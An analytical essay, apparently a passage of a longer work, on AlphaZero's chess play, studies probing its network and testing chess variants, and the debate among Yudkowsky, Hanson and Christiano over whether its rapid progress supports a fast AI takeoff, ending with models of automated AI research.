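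AlphaZero now gave up a rook for a knight and placed its other rook on f6, closing the diagonal. Stockfish had two extra pawns and a rook against a bishop, but its queen could do almost nothing. The queen escaped on move 56 only by capturing the rook on f6, where a pawn recaptured it. Stockfish resigned four moves later. It had been ahead on material for much of the game, although AlphaZero was winning.

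Most of what the public knows about this style comes from games against one opponent, Stockfish 8. An engine that evaluated trapped pieces better might have avoided such positions, and AlphaZero might then have looked less spectacular. Anyone writing a book about remarkable games also has reason to pick striking ones.

### What players took from it

Leading players responded with enthusiasm. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was pleased to see "a very dynamic style, much like my own", according to the online notes *Alpha Zero*. Peter Heine Nielsen, Magnus Carlsen's coach, compared watching the first games to watching a superior species play chess. Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero was one of his recent heroes and that his own style had become very different.

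Carlsen's account is good evidence of what he studied and admired, but weaker evidence of what caused his results, because he was also working with strong coaches and other engines. One player's experience also can't show that grandmasters in general changed their play. To test this, a researcher could, for example, count early rook-pawn advances in elite games before and after December 2017 and check whether players chose them more often in the same openings. Even a clear rise might not be due to AlphaZero, since grandmasters such as Bent Larsen were pushing rook's pawns decades before it.

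AlphaZero's influence would also be hard to separate from Leela's. Players could replay AlphaZero's published games, but they couldn't use it to analyze new positions. From 2018 they could do that with Leela, and prepare openings against particular opponents. From August 2020 they could do the same with a much stronger version of Stockfish. If rook-pawn advances became more popular in 2021, the engine on a player's own computer would be a more likely direct cause than an AlphaZero game from 2017. AlphaZero might still deserve some credit for making the idea respectable, and it does deserve credit for the method behind Leela.

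### Human ideas inside the network

Three studies used AlphaZero itself, with DeepMind's cooperation, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik co-wrote two of them. In the first, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned a broad range of human concepts, including the parts of Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation.

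Their main method was probing. The researchers took positions from human games and recorded the activity at each layer of the network. They fitted a simple linear model to predict a concept, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, from that activity. Accurate predictions on new positions would mean that the layer held the information in an easily readable form. They repeated this for different layers and for networks saved at different points in training to see where and when each concept appeared.

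Many human concepts became detectable in the network as training went on, even though nobody had taught them to it. Material was the first concept to explain much of AlphaZero's estimate of a position, and mobility and king safety became important later. The relative values of the pieces also settled close to those in chess textbooks.

Kramnik compared games by networks saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps. He found that they first improved mainly in understanding material, then in king safety when the two sides had different pieces, and finally in judging which attacks would succeed. AlphaZero began with a nearly even spread of first moves and narrowed it during training, whereas people's recorded first moves began with a heavy preference for advancing the king's pawn and became more varied over the centuries.

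A successful probe shows that the network contains certain information, but not that it uses that information to choose moves. The researchers chose the list of concepts, so this method could miss ideas people have no name for. Kramnik's account of the stages is one expert's judgement, though he is very well qualified.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The second study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023, later published in *PNAS*), looked for those unnamed ideas. Schut and colleagues began with complex positions in which earlier and later versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the line AlphaZero's search preferred from inferior lines, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

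Each candidate concept then had to pass two tests. First, another network had to learn the concept from example positions and choose better moves in new ones. Second, the concept had to be novel. To test this, the researchers compared the activity of AlphaZero's network on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts that the patterns from AlphaZero's games captured better.

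Four of the world's top grandmasters took part in the final stage. Each attempted a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied similar positions alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then attempted new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles, though by different amounts.

Four players is a very small sample, and the study had no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. If each player had an even chance of improving by luck alone, all four would improve one time in sixteen. An easier second set of puzzles, or practice with this unusual type of puzzle, could make improvement more likely still. The researchers also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, and they didn't test whether the players later used the ideas in tournament games.

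Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming optimal play. A grandmaster with limited time may sensibly prefer a slightly worse move that is easier to follow up or that sets the opponent difficult problems.

### Chess with different rules

The third study used AlphaZero to explore games that had no experts. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2020) worked with Kramnik on nine variants of chess, each with a small change to the rules. One abolished castling and another made stalemate a win. In "torpedo" chess, a pawn could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, not only from its starting square.

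The researchers trained AlphaZero separately for each variant. It then played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. Some variants produced fewer draws than standard chess, but longer thinking time made draws more common. Kramnik reviewed the games for interesting strategy, which a count of wins and draws can't measure.

The fast games also let the researchers estimate how much each piece contributed to winning. In standard chess, a knight was worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. In torpedo chess, the queen was worth only about seven pawns, because pawns could reach the far end of the board and promote much faster.

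Learning from the rules alone was an advantage here, because a new variant has no master games to copy and no established piece values to program. But the results only predict how the variants would work for people, since they come from games between two copies of a superhuman program. A rule that gives AlphaZero many draws may produce plenty of decisive games between humans, who make more mistakes. The study did not test the variants with human players under controlled conditions, and Kramnik had helped to choose the rules he assessed.

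People tried one of them, no-castling chess. Kramnik had promoted it on Chess.com in December 2019, and in 2021 he played a four-game no-castling match in Dortmund against Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion. Anand won 2.5 to 1.5.

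## Is AlphaZero evidence for a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability in a short time, such as days or months. Some people who expect one call it "foom". AlphaZero made a similar jump on a small scale when it went from random moves to superhuman chess in a few hours.

The case for AlphaZero as evidence of a fast takeoff rests on three arguments. The program did not need the knowledge of the games that humans had built up over centuries, it reached superhuman skill within hours or days, and its one simple method worked in several domains. Each of these could be true without the others, and each is open to different objections.

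### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began debating foom with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours. Hanson thought AI would improve across an economy of firms, with no single system becoming far more capable than the rest.

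In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky called DeepMind's new Go program evidence for his side of a debate with Hanson. The AlphaZero preprint appeared two months later, so his evidence came from Go alone. By his account, Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialised components to matter more than a system's basic design, which would slow any AI entering a new field. But AlphaGo Zero, built by a single laboratory, used no human Go theory and was both simpler and stronger than its predecessors.

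Yudkowsky was also struck by how Go programs had gone, in about two years, from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing the best humans. Most of his case for foom had relied on AI redesigning itself, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

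Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular jobs, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software still combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of broadly capable AI. He granted that both views were hard to disprove.

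His reply is strong on breadth but gives AlphaGo Zero too little credit. Besides adding a tool to the collection, the program replaced several specialised parts of the earlier AlphaGo and played better, which is at least weak evidence that a better design can make complexity unnecessary.

Later AI gives mixed support to the argument about human knowledge. Hanson had thought well of Cyc, a project to enter facts about the world into a database by hand, and the review of the debate counts this as a clear win for Yudkowsky. But large language models, the most general AI systems since then, begin by learning from enormous amounts of human writing, so people still had to produce the knowledge even though programmers no longer had to write it down as rules. DeepMind's design also did not stay local for long, since the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero had built a rival to the best traditional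 engine within about a year.

### Fast training and sudden progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI progress would be gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his main prediction was that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

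Christiano argued that how long a system trains is almost no evidence about takeoff, since machine-learning systems typically go from very bad to very good within days. The relevant measure is how far the finished system surpasses the best one anybody could train six months earlier. If the gap is small, the world already has something nearly as good, however quickly the new system learned.

By that test, AlphaZero's chess looks much less dramatic. It needed only four hours of training to pass Stockfish, but the Stockfish version was about a year old, and AlphaZero led it by between 52 and 100 Elo points. Its lead in Go was also modest. The large jump in Go had come earlier, when AlphaGo Zero decisively beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol.

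AlphaZero also gained a great deal of experience in those four hours. If each of the 44 million games in its full chess training had lasted an hour, they would have taken about 5,000 years to play back to back. DeepMind fit them into nine hours by using thousands of chips, and because chess takes very little computing power to simulate. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter far more than computing power, and had once guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a human-level mind. According to the review of the debate, Hanson was nearer the truth on this point.

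### Was Go ahead of its trend?

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the size of the jump in September 2021. Christiano began by measuring it in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before a game to make it even. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. So Go programs reached professional level only slightly earlier than expected from the trend.

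They then kept going. Christiano put the later program about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

The 5 is the number of years that had actually passed. Christiano called the program AlphaZero but cited the AlphaGo Zero paper, in which Silver and colleagues rated their strongest program at 5,185. That rating would put the 2012 programs at about 1,985.

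He took off at least two years for the more powerful hardware used in play. He also thought that self-play exaggerates rating differences among the strongest programs. These corrections lowered the estimate to between seven and nine years, but he then gave 10 as his best guess, without showing the calculation. Earlier in the conversation he had said five or six.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed trend. Christiano counted one stone as 230 Elo points, so a stone a year would mean 230 points a year instead of 200. The 3,200 points would then represent about 14 years of progress, which is nine years ahead of the trend before any corrections.

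Yudkowsky distrusted the choice of measure. He asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether stones make differences among professionals look much smaller than Elo does. He also doubted that the 2012 programs had been as strong as good amateurs under normal conditions. More broadly, he worried that someone looking back can always find a measure on which progress seems smooth. Christiano answered that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph of the trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

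That answers the charge of hindsight, at least for this graph. But Christiano's own figure leaves Go about a decade ahead of its trend, which is a substantial concession from someone who expects gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would predict, and measures its size by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts had verified only about five technologies in which a single advance equaled more than roughly ten years of earlier progress. Go comes close to that group, although DeepMind made the gain through several programs over about two years.

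Even this kind of jump is slower than the fastest version of foom. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky agreed that AI might go from below to above human level in two hours if it were already improving itself, but might take a couple of years if progress resembled the scaling of AlphaGo. A couple of years is close to what Christiano expected.

### Chess kept closer to its trend

Christiano preferred to use chess as the comparison. The Swedish group SSDF has published computer chess ratings for decades, and AI Impacts identifies one discontinuity in them, a jump in 2007, ten years before AlphaZero, equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress. Faster hardware may explain part of the jump, because the SSDF upgraded its test computers at about that time.

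AlphaZero never appeared on a public rating list, but its successors did. When Christiano posted the SSDF ratings in 2021, he thought the latest entry included the first neural-network version of a leading engine, and he said he did not yet know how large the effect would be. Yudkowsky guessed that the rating curve would jump for DeepMind's programs, but he had no strong view and noted that DeepMind had been aiming for generality rather than the highest rating.

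A rough calculation from Stockfish's rate of progress suggests that AlphaZero was a modest jump. Lejeune estimated that Stockfish gained about 40 Elo points in the year after version 8. At that rate, AlphaZero's lead of 52 to 100 points equalled 1.3 to 2.5 years of progress, and roughly one year had already passed since version 8. The gain of about 90 points from adding the NNUE network in 2020 equalled a little over two years of progress. Version 19's gain of up to 44 points in 2026 suggests that the old pace has roughly continued.

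These figures come from different opponents and time limits, so they cannot be combined into one precise curve. They are still well short of Christiano's ten years for Go. Neural networks also did not leave one engine far ahead of the others, as the close CCRL ratings for Fischer random chess show.

Christiano attributed the contrast to earlier investment. Programmers had worked intensively on chess for decades but had put very little effort into Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it. The first group to spend heavily on a neglected problem can make easy gains. He expected companies to spend enormous sums on AI long before it could transform the world, which would leave fewer such gains. Yudkowsky thought that researchers even in a crowded field could be looking in slightly the wrong place until somebody had a better idea.

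Handcrafted evaluation worked well in chess but badly in Go, where a position's value depends on patterns that people find hard to write down as rules. A neural network therefore removed a bottleneck in Go that chess programmers had already worked around. Draws also shrink the Elo gaps between strong chess engines, so part of the smoothness of chess progress may come from the Elo scale rather than from steady gains in skill.

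### Was playing several games the real breakthrough?

Ratings in a single game may not capture what was new about AlphaZero. Under the heading "Awesome AlphaZero", AI Impacts considers the possibility that the program was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system.

AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone had been trying to improve that ability, and it had not looked into the history. A measure can jump simply because no one had worked on it before, and such jumps are weak evidence about fields where many people are competing. AI Impacts said that a large jump on a measure researchers had already worked on would make it expect more discontinuities in AI, but that one case among many areas of research would not show where the next would occur.

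Researchers had already worked on a similar problem. Since 2005, programs in the General Game Playing competition had received the rules of unfamiliar games and had to play them without further human help. But they had only a short time to prepare, while AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, for hours or days on thousands of chips. The earlier work makes it reasonable to ask whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity, but there is no shared record of scores that could be used to measure one.

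### What the method needs

AlphaZero's method worked in games that have exact rules and a clear result and take very little compute to simulate. Yudkowsky anticipated a similar objection in 2017. He granted that Go is a closed system but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn it. If his opponents now believed that even a very fast AI cannot learn some facts about the real world quickly, he wanted them to state that assumption openly and watch for evidence against it.

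DeepMind's later program MuZero searched without being given the rules, which shows that exact rules are not essential. But it still learned from a game's score or result, and it could play as many games as its computers allowed.

AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, though it took up to three days and people first had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so AlphaProof had exact rules and a clear result, as AlphaZero did in board games. But AlphaProof started from a language model trained on human material, whereas AlphaZero started with only the rules of each game.

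David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this approach can go much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that high-quality human data is running out and cannot by itself take AI beyond what people already know. They propose that agents instead learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results. They acknowledge that programs like AlphaZero handled closed problems with one precise reward and did not extend to open-ended ones.

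Their proposal could supply feedback where there is no final score, but it does not make that feedback quick or plentiful. A student's exam may be months away and cannot be repeated 44 million times. AI companies have moved partway toward the proposal. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say that later training stages, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as learning from human text, or more.

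### Superhuman programs with blind spots

Even within games, the method can leave serious gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained to exploit KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine that learned largely through self-play. The programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat them. They won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where it failed to detect that a large group of its stones was in danger. Human experts learned to use the same trick.

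Another weakness appears in Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The perfect strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the numbers are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single 1, so the right move is to take two objects from the first pile, leaving 001, 100 and 101.

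This rule is hard for a network to learn from play because adding or removing one object can turn a win into a loss. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), found that an AlphaZero-style program struggled with Nim and that adjusting its settings hardly helped. When the network cannot tell good positions from bad ones, it guides the search poorly and the search produces poor training data, so the cycle of improvement never properly starts. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis says such programs can become "competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions".

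Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured the problem in two other games whose best moves a computer can calculate. In Connect Four, their AlphaZero-style program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but all 60 of its test games contained at least one mistake. They also tried Chomp, in which players bite pieces off a rectangular board and lose if they take the poisoned corner. In sample games on square boards, the program found every winning move. On a 10-by-11 board, it chose a best move only 47% of the time, and its first move was always wrong.

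The researchers then added a training signal from the perfect solver, and the program played all 60 games on the 10 by 11 board without a mistake. The network could therefore learn to play those games correctly, but self-play had not trained it to do so. The same signal raised the Connect Four figure only to 85%.

These were small academic programs, and DeepMind's resources might have produced better results. Perfect play is also a higher standard than beating people, and AI does not need to be perfect to transform the world. The failures matter more for the argument about generality, because self-play that succeeds in three games may still not find the underlying rule in a fourth, even a children's game.

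### What if AI research worked like AlphaZero?

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano conceded that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, it would happen extremely fast. How closely AI research resembles a board game remains an open question.

Genewein and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a system that improved through data while its design stayed fixed. AI that improved its own design would also change the learning method, the network or the chips. It would need a reliable way to judge whether a new design was better, and Genewein and colleagues warn that progress may stall without one. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for large experiments and new hardware.

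AlphaZero's own feedback loop also slowed down. Its shogi rating levelled off during training, which shows that a loop can start very fast and still run into diminishing returns.

Whether AI research would do the same depends on two competing effects. Better AI can do more and better research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared past gains in AI software with the growth in research effort behind them. For example, the computing power needed to run an image recognition system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort grew. In their model, fully automated research would therefore keep accelerating, perhaps producing dramatically better AI within months on the same hardware.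 They warn that long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow it down.

In Christiano's simple picture of such acceleration, AI's output doubles every year while people do the research. Once AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. These times never add up to more than 12 months, so on paper growth becomes unlimited within a year. In practice some bottleneck would stop it. Christiano thought the extreme version, in which AI fully replaces human researchers after having had little effect on the economy, was coherent but unlikely.

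AI already speeds up parts of AI research. Genewein and colleagues give faster coding as an example. They also cite AlphaEvolve, which has discovered new algorithms by using a language model to guide a search for better programs. That search resembles AlphaZero's training in an important way, because a computer can run each candidate program and score the result.

Much research is harder to score. When Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025, AI systems could outperform human experts on some AI research tasks limited to two hours, but people did better when both had more time. The systems also struggled with longer and less well-defined work. In their model, the acceleration begins only when AI can do all the research, including those harder parts.

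Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that human-level AI would eventually play a significant role in AI research, but they say the dynamics of self-improvement are poorly understood. Self-improvement might stall fairly quickly, or it might need rapidly growing resources to continue. They suggest looking for scaling laws that could predict, from the early stages of self-improvement, when and at what level it would stop.
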